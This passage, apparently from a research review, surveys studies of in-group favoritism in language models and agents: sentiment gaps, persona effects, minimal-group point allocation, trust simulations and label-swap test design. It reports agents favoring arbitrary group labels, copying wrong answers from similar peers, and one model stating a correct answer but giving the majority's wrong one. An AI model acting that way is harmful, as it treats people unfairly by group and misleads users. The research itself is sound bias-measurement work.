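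It is therefore uncertain how well the boat race models human discrimination. Some evidence suggests that agents of this kind can reproduce human group behavior. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), people and agents played a game in which a group has to maintain a shared resource. Being identifiable instead of anonymous affected people and agents in the same way, and both solved the problem by taking turns. But those agents were part of a model built to represent cooperation based on reputation, while the boat-race agents had to learn the value of a good reputation for themselves and mostly failed to learn it without a crown.

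## Do language models favor "us" over "them" in what they say?

Unlike the boat-race agents, which learned to rely on color by playing a game, a language model can acquire a group bias from text written by people who have such biases. Its training doesn't reward it for favoring a group, but if writers more often follow "We are" with "proud" and "They are" with "lying", a model that learns to predict text will give those words higher probabilities in the same places.

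Researchers have used the term "in-group favoritism" for different behaviors in language models. A model may write more warmly about "us" than about "them". It may also favor a character's group when a prompt tells it to play that character. Neither behavior shows a *standing preference*, a tendency to favor the model's own group that persists when the wording and the role change.

### Completing "We are" and "They are"

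Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) ran the largest study of sentiment, *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*. They tested 77 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and collected about 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are" from each. A program trained to judge the tone of Twitter posts labeled every sentence positive, neutral or negative. For example, it labeled a GPT-2 sentence describing "a group of talented young people" as positive.

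Among the 56 models that could simply continue the opening words "We are" or "They are", the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher after "They are". Only four models showed no significant gap in positive sentences, and six showed none in negative ones.

If 30% of a model's "They are" sentences are positive, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Odds 93% higher are 0.83, which means about 45% of its "We are" sentences are positive. That gap is large, but smaller than the 93% increase in positive sentences that a reader might infer from the odds.

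Hu and colleagues ran the same analysis on human sentences from four large collections of web text of the kind used to train models. The two gaps in those sentences were 68% and 70%. Most of the models were statistically indistinguishable from the human average, as you'd expect if they had learned the pattern from their training text. Larger models were no more positive about "us" than smaller ones, and only very slightly more negative about "them".

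But the gap may reflect how people present themselves rather than an attitude toward outsiders. People often write "We are" to introduce a company or a club, usually in flattering terms, and a model could learn this habit. "They are" might also refer to objects, such as a pair of shoes. The results were similar when the researchers controlled for topic, and ten other ways of scoring sentiment broadly agreed, but neither check rules out a general convention about how people describe themselves.

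### What further training changes

A *base model* has only learned to predict text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions (*instruction tuning*) and to give answers that people rate highly (*preference tuning*). Many tuned models can't continue the words "We are" on their own, so Hu and colleagues gave them a random sentence from the web as context and asked for a sentence starting with "We are".

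The tuned models showed smaller gaps, and in several of them the gaps weren't significant. In comparisons of related models, instruction tuning reduced negativity about "them" but not positivity about "us", while preference tuning reduced both. Some of the reduction after preference tuning may come from the prompt, because the preference-tuned models got a longer prompt than the base models, which got the bare one. A few models could answer both prompts, and the longer prompt reduced both gaps in one of these models and increased both in another.

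To test whether training text causes the gap, Hu and colleagues *fine-tuned* (further trained) three families of older models on Twitter posts by US Republicans and Democrats.

| | Extra odds of a positive sentence after "We are" | Extra odds of a negative sentence after "They are" |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 86% | 83% |
| After fine-tuning | 361% | 550% |

After training on Republican posts, GPT-2 continued "They are" with "the evil Democrats who have failed America". "They" meant a particular opponent here, so the experiment shows that models learn partisan hostility from text, but not how models would write about a group with no history of hostility.

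The researchers then filtered the posts before fine-tuning. They used a word list to find sentences about "us" or "them" and removed the positive ones about "us", the negative ones about "them", or both. Removing half of these sentences made little difference. Removing all of one kind narrowed the gaps more, and removing all of both kinds brought them down to roughly the level of the original GPT-2 or below and left almost no extra positivity about "us".

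This is good evidence that the gap depends on the training text, but weaker evidence that filtering is a remedy. Hu and colleagues tried filtering only on the smallest GPT-2, and the filter removed the same kind of sentence that their test measured. They also filtered only the posts, because training a model from scratch would have cost too much. A filter like this deletes ordinary pride and fair criticism along with prejudice, and they acknowledge a conflict between reducing bias and representing what people think.

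### Real conversations and newer models

The gap also appears in ordinary use. Hu and colleagues took every sentence beginning "We are" or "They are" from two public collections of conversations with language models. In the models' sentences, the odds of a positive sentence were 80% higher for "us" and the odds of a negative one were 57% higher for "them". In users' sentences, the figures were 86% and 158%. An earlier version of the study, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), reports 71% and 40% for ChatGPT, the model in one collection, and 92% and 78% for the 25 models in the other. The models' sentences partly reflect what users requested, since a model that drafts a company's announcement will write "We are" on the company's behalf.

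These models are all old now. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment in Mandarin with ten newer Chinese models, including versions of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3, though none is a leading model today. Nearly all of them showed a gap in the same direction, but it was often small. Many of the odds were at most 20% higher, and a 20% increase would raise the share of positive sentences in the earlier example from 30% to 34%. The language, models and prompts all differed from the English study, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the bias has declined over time.

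Instruction tuning often reduced the gap in sentiment, but sentences about "them" still tended to score as slightly more toxic (rude or disrespectful). The gap also depended on the group. When Liu and colleagues named a group in the prompt ("As X, we are"), a Qwen3 base model showed a large sentiment gap for nationality but little or none for ethnicity. For sexual orientation, sentences with "we" scored as more toxic than sentences with "they". A general preference for "us" would not reverse like this, so the models may be reproducing how people write about each group.

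Liu and colleagues also examined Chinese conversations from one of the collections that Hu and colleagues had used. In these, the models' sentences showed a clear gap between "us" and "them", while the users' sentences showed almost none. In English, users had been more negative about "them" than the models were. It's therefore unclear whether models generally strengthen or weaken their users' bias.

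### Giving the model an identity

Other researchers assign the model a group. In 2024, a team at KAIST, a South Korean university, published two studies of this kind, both on models that newer ones have since replaced. In *I Am Not Them*, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024) told GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 to be someone who cares far more about individualism, in three Western languages, or collectivism, in three East Asian ones. They asked the models to rate their agreement with 17 statements from 1 to 9, with and without this *persona*, and repeated each question 100 times.

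The study measured in-group bias as the rise in agreement with the persona's own values, and out-group bias as the fall in agreement with the opposite values. The fall was larger than the rise in every model, with a ratio ranging from 1.84 in Llama 2 to 5.18 in Gemini Pro.

Much of this difference comes from the scale. In English, GPT-3.5's agreement with individualism started at 7.00 and rose by 1.49 of a possible 2 points (75%). Its agreement with collectivism started at 7.37 and fell by 3.96 of a possible 6.37 points (62%). As a share of the possible change, GPT-3.5's in-group shift was the larger of the two in four of the six languages.

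In *Persona Setting Pitfall*, Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) assigned political identities to language models, mainly GPT-4o. The table shows GPT-4o's average agreement with six statements from each side, on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

| Assigned identity | Republican statements | Democratic statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.53 | 2.43 |
| Republican | 0.90 | −0.54 |
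| Democrat | −2.54 | 2.84 |

The Republican identity moved both averages a long way, but the prompt combined the party name with an instruction to believe that the government should provide fewer services. A model that follows that instruction has to reject some of the Democratic statements. When Dong and colleagues used only the party name or only the belief, the averages moved in the same direction but much less. A model can also disagree with a policy without treating its supporters worse.

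In a version about gender, when GPT-4o was told to suppose it was a man, it objected more strongly to hostile statements about men and less strongly to those about women. When it was told to suppose it was a woman, it objected slightly less to hostile statements about either gender. This second result was an exception, because in-group favoritism would have made it object more to the statements about women.

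### A similar peer or a correct one

Opinions have no right answer, so it's hard to tell from them how much a persona worsens a model's answers. *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that have right answers. An agent with an assigned persona first answers a question alone. It then sees answers from two peers, one with a persona similar to its own and one with a dissimilar persona, and answers again. The researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B on seven sets of questions.

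In one condition, the two peers gave different wrong answers, so the agent had no reason to favor either for being right. On questions the agent had first answered correctly, the researchers measured how much more often it switched to the similar peer's answer than to the dissimilar peer's. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, this difference was at most 4 percentage points for all three models when the peers were almost equally similar to the agent. When one peer was nearly identical to the agent and the other was unrelated, the difference was about 21 points for GPT-4o, 20 for DeepSeek-V3 and 36 for Qwen3-8B.

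In other conditions, one of the peers was right. The table shows how often the agents' final answers were correct on MMLU-Pro when the peers differed most.

| Model | Both peers wrong | Only the dissimilar peer right | Only the similar peer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 made little use of a correct answer from a dissimilar peer, but similarity mattered less when the agent heard from only one peer. Averaged over all levels of similarity, GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 38.3% of the time from a similar peer and 30.8% of the time from a dissimilar one. Qwen3-8B usually adopted the wrong answer from either, at rates of 75.5% and 72.6%.

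When Lei and colleagues hid the peers' personas, the preference almost disappeared, so the descriptions caused it. But the descriptions convey more than similarity. In the sample prompt, the agent is a software engineer, the similar peer is a data scientist who values analytical thinking, and the dissimilar one is an artist who values intuition. Trusting the data scientist on an exam question may be a judgment about expertise. This advantage should partly cancel out across the experiment's varied personas, since an artist agent would have an artist as its similar peer. To rule out expertise as an explanation, researchers would have to vary it separately from similarity.

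GPT-4o's preference was stronger in subjects where it was less accurate (r = −0.70 across 57 subjects). Lei and colleagues interpret this as the agent relying more on identity when a question is hard. The correlation also fits statistical discrimination, since a rough sign of who is reliable is most useful to an agent that doesn't know the answer.

Telling the agent to judge each answer by whether it was correct, regardless of who gave it, was the simplest of the three remedies tested and worked best. This result is what you'd expect if the agent had sided with the similar peer because it took that to be part of its role.

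### Does a model have a side of its own?

The persona studies are evidence about role-play, because the favored side changes when the prompt assigns a different identity. *Truth or Tribe* shows that role-play can also affect answers to factual questions, but the prompt still assigns the agent's group. The prompt "We are" assigns no identity, but the model's completions don't show that it counts itself as one of "us".

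GPT-4o's agreement with Democratic statements is the closest thing to a standing preference in these studies. It appeared when the model had no assigned identity and when Dong and colleagues told it to be a human or a political independent. This is a lean toward certain opinions, which an agent can hold without favoring Democrats as fellow group members.

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues looked for the source of the gap inside four older models, the newest of which was Llama 3 8B (*Localized, unstable, and entangled*, 2026). They replaced the signal on particular connections in the network with the signal from an altered prompt, then measured how much the gap changed. A small share of the connections accounted for much of the gap. But the connections behind positive text about "us" only partly overlapped with those behind negative text about "them", and the important connections changed after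 fine-tuning. Interfering with the important connections also made the models worse at ordinary language tasks.

These results are evidence against a single, separate mechanism for favoring "us", although a preference could still be spread across a network. Prama and colleagues say the gap doesn't imply that a model has a social identity.

None of these experiments used minimal groups. Models have already read about Republicans, women and collectivists in their training text, and people with similar personas share interests and skills. Lei and colleagues deliberately replaced Tajfel's arbitrary labels with similarity. Even "we" and "they", which name no group, have long-established patterns of use. If a model treats any of these groups differently, the reason may be what it has learned about that group rather than membership itself.

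## Do language-model agents favor arbitrary labels when they act?

An experimenter can stop a language model from relying on a group's reputation by inventing a group that has none. No training text describes the character of "Group B" at a made-up school, so something else must explain why a model gives Group B less. The model may have learned from its training text how groups in general behave, or it may recognize Tajfel's experiment. In most of the several such tests that researchers ran in 2026, models favored their own label, though how strongly depends heavily on the wording of the task, on whether the model has to give up anything itself, and on the model.

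### Tajfel's matrices with 64 agents

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) stayed closest to the original design in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*. They ran 64 agents on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave each one the profile of a middle-school student, with a name, interests and a personality. They then split the agents at random into two equal groups. In each trial, an agent chose one of thirteen columns in a matrix, and that column set the points for two other students. Like the boys in Bristol, the agent could not award points to itself.

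The researchers used three kinds of matrix, which differ in how much the out-group loses when the in-group gains. When the recipients came from different groups, the in-group student was always in the top row, so a lower column number means more favoritism. The table shows the payments at column 1 and at the even split in column 7, with the in-group student's payment first. It then shows the average column the agents chose.

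| Matrix | Column 1 | Column 7 | Both recipients in-group | Both out-group | One of each | One of each, other group human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-penalty | 12 / −21 | 0 / 0 | 6.78 | 6.72 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Equal-penalty | 18 / 6 | 12 / 12 | 6.84 | 6.88 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half-penalty | 19 / −14 | −2 / −2 | 6.78 | 6.47 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents stayed close to the even split. When the recipients came from different groups, the agents moved toward column 1, a statistically significant shift in all three matrices. The average choice in the half-penalty matrix was close to column 3, which gives the in-group student 11 points and takes 10 from the out-group student. The shift also grew over repeated trials, as the agents wrote down reflections and reread them. When the researchers swapped the rows of the equal-penalty matrix, the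 choices moved toward the other end, so the agents weren't simply picking low numbers.

These matrices can't show what the agents were trying to achieve, because column 1 gives the in-group student both the highest payment and the biggest lead. Some of Tajfel's matrices made the boys choose between the two. The prompt also told each agent that its final outcome depended on how others allocated points to it. Rabbie and his colleagues objected to this feature of Tajfel's design. Paying every agent a fixed amount would show whether the shift occurred because agents expected favors in return.

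In another condition, the researchers put all 64 agents in one group and told them that the other group was entirely human. The favoritism disappeared, as the last column of the table shows. This depended on the agents believing that the humans were real, and the favoritism returned when they had reason to doubt it.

Wang and colleagues think that models generally tend to favor their own group, but that a separate learned norm of treating humans well limits this tendency. That is plausible, since developers train models to be helpful to people. But "human" is not an arbitrary label, so this condition changed what the group boundary meant as well as who was on the other side. The agents' profiles also described them as schoolchildren, so it's unclear whether the agents took themselves to be machines dealing with people. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether AI systems would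 side with each other against humans.

### Small differences over 500 turns

A single payment can't show what a slight preference does over time. Lee (2026), in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, simulated twenty agents, ten labeled Kappa and ten labeled Tilon, for 500 turns. On each turn, an agent met a random partner and could compliment the partner, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticize.

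Every agent had a trust score for every other agent, starting at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A compliment raised the two partners' trust in each other by 0.15, while a neutral greeting left it unchanged. The agents could see their own trust scores when they chose an action.

In one run, an agent labeled Kappa had a trust score of 0.50 for each of two partners, one labeled Tilon and the other Kappa. It greeted the Tilon partner neutrally and complimented the Kappa partner on its next turn.

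Lee tested six fairly small *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Each model played every version of the simulation 20 times, each time with a different random seed, which determines chance events such as who meets whom. The table shows the agents' average final trust in their own group minus their average final trust in the other group.

| Model | Labels hidden | Labels visible | Labels visible, cooperation limited |
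|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | −0.003 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Falcon 3 10B | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | −0.003 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.002 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.006 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

Every model developed a bias toward its own group when labels were visible, and none did when they were hidden. Lee compares the lack of bias under hidden labels with self-categorization theory, in which a group affects behavior only when it is salient. But an agent can't favor a group it can't see, so the hidden condition mainly confirms that nothing else in the simulation produced the bias.

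Lee also reports values of d between 0.84 and 4.52 for the effect of showing the labels. Lee calculated them by dividing the effect by how much it varied between matched runs, which makes them much larger than the usual d, so they can't be compared with the d of 0.32 for people.

#### How the differences add up

When labels were visible, Llama complimented in-group partners about 12 percentage points more often than out-group partners. Each compliment adds 0.15 to trust, so in-group pairs gained about 0.018 more trust per meeting on average than out-group pairs. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so over 500 turns each pair meets about 2.6 times, and the expected trust gap is 2.6 × 0.018, or about 0.047. The actual gap was somewhat smaller, at 0.033, as you'd expect when trust can't rise above 1.

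The gap was still growing at turn 500, so a longer simulation would probably have produced a larger one. Lee describes the process as compounding, because the agents see their trust scores and may be kinder to those they already trust. But simple addition, without compounding, is enough to explain a gap this size. By Lee's calibration, each percentage point of difference adds about 0.012 to the gap. That would give Llama a gap of 0.14, about four times the one observed.

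#### Why a count of actions misses the bias

The Llama agents compliment in-group partners about 91% of the time and out-group partners about 79% of the time. An auditor who counted compliments, criticisms and neutral actions without checking who received them would miss this difference. Compliments make up about 85% of all actions, and showing the labels changes the overall share of each action by at most 0.6 percentage points, because the extra compliments to the in-group offset the missing ones to the out-group.

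None of the models criticized or gossiped more when the labels were visible. Qwen3's mix of actions shifted by about 10 points from compliments to cooperation, which would be unlikely to concern an auditor. The bias shows up only when the counts are broken down by the recipient's label.

#### Why scarcity didn't increase it

Sherif's camp studies suggest that scarcity should make groups less generous to each other. To test this, Lee allowed each agent to cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its turns, and the simulation changed any further attempt to a neutral greeting. The bias didn't increase significantly in any of the six models, and its average fell in all of them.

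The limit removed some of the actions through which agents had favored their group. Qwen3 cooperated with in-group partners 15.8 percentage points more often than with out-group partners without the limit, and 7.0 points more often with it. Compliments remained unlimited, and some models gave them to nearly everyone. Llama complimented 96% of in-group partners and 91% of out-group partners in this version, which left little room for a difference.

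The groups also had nothing to compete for, since each agent had its own allowance and using it took nothing from the other group. In Sherif's study, by contrast, the boys competed for prizes that only one group could win.

### Does the prompt suggest the answer?

In the matrices, the group label is almost the only information an agent has about the two recipients. In the Kappa and Tilon simulation, the prompt repeats the labels on every turn. A model that tries to infer what its user wants may infer that it is supposed to use the labels, as Tajfel's boys may have done.

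In the main version of Lee's experiment, an agent could see up to 21 labels per turn, because the list of trust scores gave every agent's group. In one control, Lee removed the labels from that list, leaving only the agent's own label and its current partner's. Agents from all six models still favored their own group, and the effect was 34% (Llama) to 80% (Mistral) as large as in the main version. Repeating the labels therefore strengthened the bias but wasn't needed to produce it.

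In the other control, the prompt stated explicitly that sticking together could give the agents' group an advantage and that the groups were in competition. The bias fell in four of the six models, for example from 0.038 to about zero in Mistral. If the bias came from following hints, this stronger hint should have increased it, so Lee concludes that following the prompt isn't the main explanation.

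That conclusion is too strong. Under the explicit prompt, Llama, Mistral and Gemma complimented their partners on 98–99% of turns, which left almost no room for a difference between the two groups. The neutral prompt may also have acted as a hint. When Lee recorded the models' stated reasons, Qwen3's reason for one neutral greeting was that the two agents were "from rival groups", though the prompt had not mentioned a rivalry. A model's stated reason may not be what caused its choice, but this one shows that a model can read a rivalry into two group labels.

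In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested the effect of the prompt's wording more directly. An agent divided ten points between one peer from its own group and one from another, and the prompt said the agent would receive nothing either way. In more than half of the trials, the agent gave all ten points to the peer from its own group. This share fell to 25% when Chen deleted only the sentence about receiving nothing. When Chen let the agent keep points for itself, it never gave all ten to that peer.

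Chen measured the *label effect* by taking how many more points agents gave the in-group peer than the out-group peer when labels were visible, then subtracting the same difference when labels were hidden. When agents could not keep points for themselves, twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models had a label effect of more than 3 points. Letting these twelve models keep points cut their median effect from about 6 points to about 2. Chen concludes that the large effects in earlier studies, none of which let agents keep points, are mostly a product of that design.

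Part of this drop occurs because agents that keep some points have fewer to divide unequally. In one test, agents kept about four points, and the label effect was about 2.6. Assuming they would have treated the two peers equally without labels, the in-group peer received about 4.3 of the six points they gave away, or 72%. When giving is free, an effect of 6 points corresponds to an in-group share of 80%. When giving left agents with fewer points for themselves, they gave away far fewer points but divided them only somewhat less unevenly.

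Small changes in the prompt's wording also changed the label effect in the free task, which varied by 3 to 5 points out of 10 across four versions. Just replacing "group" with "team" pushed GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra to the maximum. When the agents could keep points, the label effect stayed small in every version. A score from a single free-giving prompt is therefore a poor estimate of how much a model favors its group in general.

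### Models have read about Tajfel

Many textbooks describe Tajfel's experiments, so a model may reproduce the boys' pattern of choices because it was trained on accounts of them. Researchers call it *contamination* when the answers to a test are in the training data.

Models sometimes copy human biases they read about. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave ChatGPT-4o and a Qwen model reports of human behavior that clearly didn't reflect what people preferred, and the models still followed the reported behavior. Yechiam and Tarabeih warn that scientific papers on bias can become "self-fulfilling prophecies" for language models. But the reports were in the prompt, so the experiments don't measure how much a model copies from papers it read in training.

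*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) looked for contamination in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The prompts either named the psychology experiment or presented the same task as a routine exercise. They used either Tajfel's Klee and Kandinsky groups or nonsense names assigned by a coin flip, and they gave the model no persona, an agreeable one or a skeptical one.

Bose measured favoritism by subtracting the out-group's points from the in-group's and dividing by the total. When the prompt named the study and gave the agent either no persona or the agreeable one, this index was 0.215 to 0.248 for the painters' groups and 0.134 to 0.146 for the invented ones. The in-group therefore received about 61 or 62 of every 100 points in the painters' version and about 57 in the invented one. The skeptical persona lowered the index to about 0.08. Bose's comparison figure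 for people is about 0.35.

The lower index for invented groups would fit a model that had partly memorized Tajfel's results. But members of the Klee group also share a taste in paintings, while people sorted by a coin flip share only their group label. The model may have favored the Klee group more because of that shared taste, and comparing these two versions can't separate this effect from memorization. Billig and Tajfel removed the same complication from the human experiments in 1973.

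Another of Bose's experiments gives clearer evidence that naming a study in the prompt can produce its textbook result. It copied Solomon Asch's conformity test, in which a person compares the lengths of lines after several others have given the same wrong answer. gpt-oss-120B never followed the majority when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt did name it, the model followed the majority 83.3% of the time, and 39.2% of the time when invented symbols replaced the lines. In some replies, it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's wrong one. Two Llama models almost never conformed in either case.

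Other minimal-group studies usually don't name Tajfel in their prompts, but a model may still recognize the experiment from its thirteen-column matrix and two arbitrary groups. To test this, Bose suggests giving a model the wrong name for an experiment and checking whether it acts out the named experiment or responds to the actual task.

Chen tried a different way around the problem, by giving agents a scripted history that contradicts the textbook finding. In it, members of the agent's own group had spent ten rounds favoring the other group. All fifteen OpenAI models then gave more to the other group, by 0.8 to 9.0 points out of 10. When everyone in the history had split points evenly, the models favored their own group by at most 1.6 points.

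Contamination can't explain these choices, because a model repeating Tajfel's results wouldn't favor the out-group. But the agents had just seen ten rounds of behavior when they made them. An agent given only a label, as participants were in the original experiment, may still be relying on its training data.

### When the model won't answer

Some models refuse to divide points by group. In Bose's study, gpt-oss-120B sometimes answered only that it was sorry but couldn't comply. Bose at first counted these replies as unreadable output, because the program searched for refusals with straight apostrophes and the model used curly ones.

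The table shows how often the model refused when it had no persona, with 160 trials in each condition.

| Groups | Study not named | Study named |
|---|---|---|
| Klee and Kandinsky | 14.4% | 23.8% |
| Nonsense names, coin flip | 19.4% | 10.0% |

Naming the study increased refusals for the painters' groups and reduced them for the invented ones. Bose suggests that, for the invented groups, the name made it clear that the task was a harmless exercise. With either persona, the model refused at most 4.4% of the time. Bose didn't test a persona without personality traits, so any assigned identity might have had this effect.

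Refusals distort the favoritism index because it includes only the trials that the model answered. Suppose the index is 0.22 among the answers and the model refused 23.8% of the trials. If the model had split the points evenly in those trials, the index for all trials would be 0.17. It would be 0.41 if the model had given everything to the in-group, and −0.07 if it had given everything to the out-group. These extremes are unlikely, but they show that a difference of 0.1 between two conditions means little when their refusal rates differ this much.

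Forcing the model to answer wouldn't completely solve the problem. An agent that refuses to divide points by an arbitrary label treats both groups alike in that trial, and a researcher studying how it would act in practice should count that as a result. The safest approach is to report the refusals next to the index, as Bose does.

### Do the newest models do it?

Lee's models have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. The most capable commercial models go through much more training to shape their behavior, which Lee says could suppress the bias or change its form. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model, and Bose's minimal-group test covered only one model.

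Chen's experiment, published in October 2026, includes much newer models. Chen divided eight agents at a time into two groups with arbitrary names, and changed the names from one set of agents to the next. The table shows the label effect for some of the models, in points out of 10. Chen measured it after the agents had played ten rounds, but withheld the record of those rounds so that they couldn't use it.

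| Model | Giving is free | Agent can keep points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.55 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.68 | 2.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 showed no label effect when giving was free, and almost none when they could keep points for themselves. These are the clearest null results so far, and they contradict the idea that every language model favors an arbitrary in-group. But newer models aren't consistently less biased. When giving was free, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra gave nearly everything to their own group, far more than the older and smaller GPT-4.1 nano.

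Models that split points evenly in the first round can still discriminate after they see others do it. When Astra agents played ten rounds with each other, they split points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, so none of them saw a group favor itself. Chen then gave Astra a scripted history in which each group had favored itself. With the labels hidden at the moment of choice but the peers' names still visible, Astra favored its own group by 5.61 points and Sonnet 5.5 did so by 5.74. Opus 5.5 favored its own group by only 0.83 points, but it favored the other group by 3.23 after seeing its own group favor the other one.

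Each of these figures comes from at most eight groups of agents per model, and fifteen of the eighteen models come from one company. Chen also didn't test Anthropic's most capable model. The developers may have trained the newest models to divide things evenly when they have no information about merit or need. Such a habit might not carry over to less obvious choices, such as whom to compliment. Running Lee's simulation on Astra or Opus 5.5 would show whether it does.

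A model that belongs to no group can also learn to treat arbitrary groups differently. Wu and colleagues found this in a hiring game with four invented groups, where newer and larger models sorted the groups into different jobs more strongly. They argue that removing the biases a model has absorbed from text isn't enough, because the model can form new ones from its own experience.

This is learned stratification rather than in-group favoritism, because the model doesn't belong to any of the four groups. It hires a Tufa applicant for a certain kind of job because an earlier Tufa applicant did well in it. A researcher could test for in-group favoritism in the same game by telling some models they are Tufa and others they are Weki, then checking whether that changes which jobs the Tufa applicants get.

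## How does swapping labels separate marker from behavior?

A *label-swap test* can show whether an agent cooperates based on markers or behavior. Watching it play more of its training game can't show this. The researcher changes only the markers the agents carry and checks whether the focal agent cooperates any differently. If it does, the marker caused the difference, because nothing else changed.

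### Measuring the effect of a marker

The effect of a marker is the rate at which the focal agent cooperates with a partner carrying the in-group marker, minus the rate at which it cooperates with the same partner carrying the out-group marker:

effect = P(cooperate | in-group marker) − P(cooperate | out-group marker)

Both rates have to come from the same situations and from partners with the same policy. In the maze, a researcher could save many moments at which a player is waiting at the gate, some with helpful players and some with obstructive ones. The researcher would then replay each moment to a red agent twice, once with the player in red and once in blue. With invented numbers, the share of gates the agent opens might look like this:

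| | Player shown in red | Player shown in blue |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful player | 90% | 60% |
| Obstructive player | 40% | 10% |

An ordinary training game contains only helpful red players and obstructive blue ones, so an observer would see a gap of 80 points between the colors. The other two cells, helpful blue players and obstructive red ones, show that color accounts for 30 points of that gap and behavior for 50. The effects may not always add up this way. An agent might use color only with players who haven't been helpful, so it's worth measuring the effect of color separately for helpful and obstructive partners.

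The repainted player also has to keep behaving as before. If the other players can see its new color, they may block it, and it will act differently even though its policy is the same. The researcher can avoid this by changing the color only in the focal agent's view. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues added their crowns this way.

### What three rules predict

Suppose the focal agent is red and opens the gate for a red player who has been helpful. Three rules could explain this, and they predict different behavior when the markers change.

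| Change | "Help those who look like me" | "Help red" | "Help those who behave helpfully" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Open | Open | Open |
| Swap the partner's marker | Leave shut | Leave shut | Open |
| Swap the focal agent's own marker | Leave shut | Open | Open |
| Swap both markers | Open | Leave shut | Open |
| Hide all markers | Unclear | Unclear | Open |

Repainting only the partner separates the behavior rule from the two color rules, but doesn't separate the color rules from each other. To do that, the researcher has to repaint the focal agent, either alone or with the partner. If only the focal agent changes color, it shuts the gate under "help those who look like me" and opens it under "help red". If both players turn blue, it opens the gate under the first rule and shuts it under the second. If the agent follows exactly one of the three rules, any two of the three swaps are enough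 to identify which one.

Hiding the markers is less informative than swapping them. An agent with a color rule then has no color to apply it to, so its behavior depends on how its network handles the missing input. If cooperation falls, the agent was probably using the markers, but it could have been following either color rule. Lee's finding that bias disappears when labels are hidden has the same limit.

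An agent that opens the gate for everybody would also match the last column of the table. To show that cooperation depends on the partner's behavior, the researcher also has to change how the partner behaves while keeping its marker the same.

### Has anyone swapped colors on game agents?

No published experiment seems to swap colors on agents trained in team games and measure whether their cooperation follows the color. In the closest experiment, from *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, agents chose between a red and a blue partner, but they had no teams, and the researchers didn't change the color of the agent making the choice.

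Tests of team-trained agents often change the players instead of swapping the labels. In the capture-the-flag tests in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), for example, agents face opponents they never met in training, and in some tests they also have unfamiliar teammates. The most thorough label swap so far used language models.

### Shuffled names in groups of language models

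In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9, 12 or 25 agents in games they could only win as a group. The agents ran on fairly small open-weight models from three, four or five families: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and, in the largest groups, GLM. In some groups every family had the same number of agents, and in others one family had more than the rest.

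The researchers varied what the agents knew about each other. In the unlabeled condition, agents saw only numbered names, such as "agent_0". In the labeled condition, each agent saw its own model family and everyone else's. In the mislabeled condition, the researchers shuffled the family names so that every agent had the wrong one. They also repeated the labeled and mislabeled conditions with colors, such as teal and coral, instead of family names.

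In each round, every agent cast a vote and sent a message to two others of its choice, who saw the vote along with the message. There were three tasks:

- In Leader Election, the group had to give one candidate at least three quarters of the votes within 20 rounds.
- In Exclusion, the agents voted to remove each other one at a time, which took about two thirds of the votes. They won if they got the group down to the size of its smallest family before time ran out.
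- In the third task, the agents discussed a hard science question from a test called GPQA-Diamond while electing a leader, whose answer became the group's answer.

None of the tasks rewarded an agent for supporting its own family.

#### Did the groups split along the labels?

To find out who followed whom, the researchers recorded how often an agent's next vote matched a vote that another agent had just sent it. A standard algorithm then grouped agents that tended to vote alike into clusters. The researchers compared these clusters with the labels using *adjusted mutual information* (AMI).

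Mutual information measures how much an agent's cluster tells you about its label. In small groups, even random clusters will match the labels to some extent. With nine agents, three labels and three random clusters of three, the mutual information averages 31% of its maximum. AMI corrects for this:

AMI = (observed − expected by chance) / (maximum − expected by chance)

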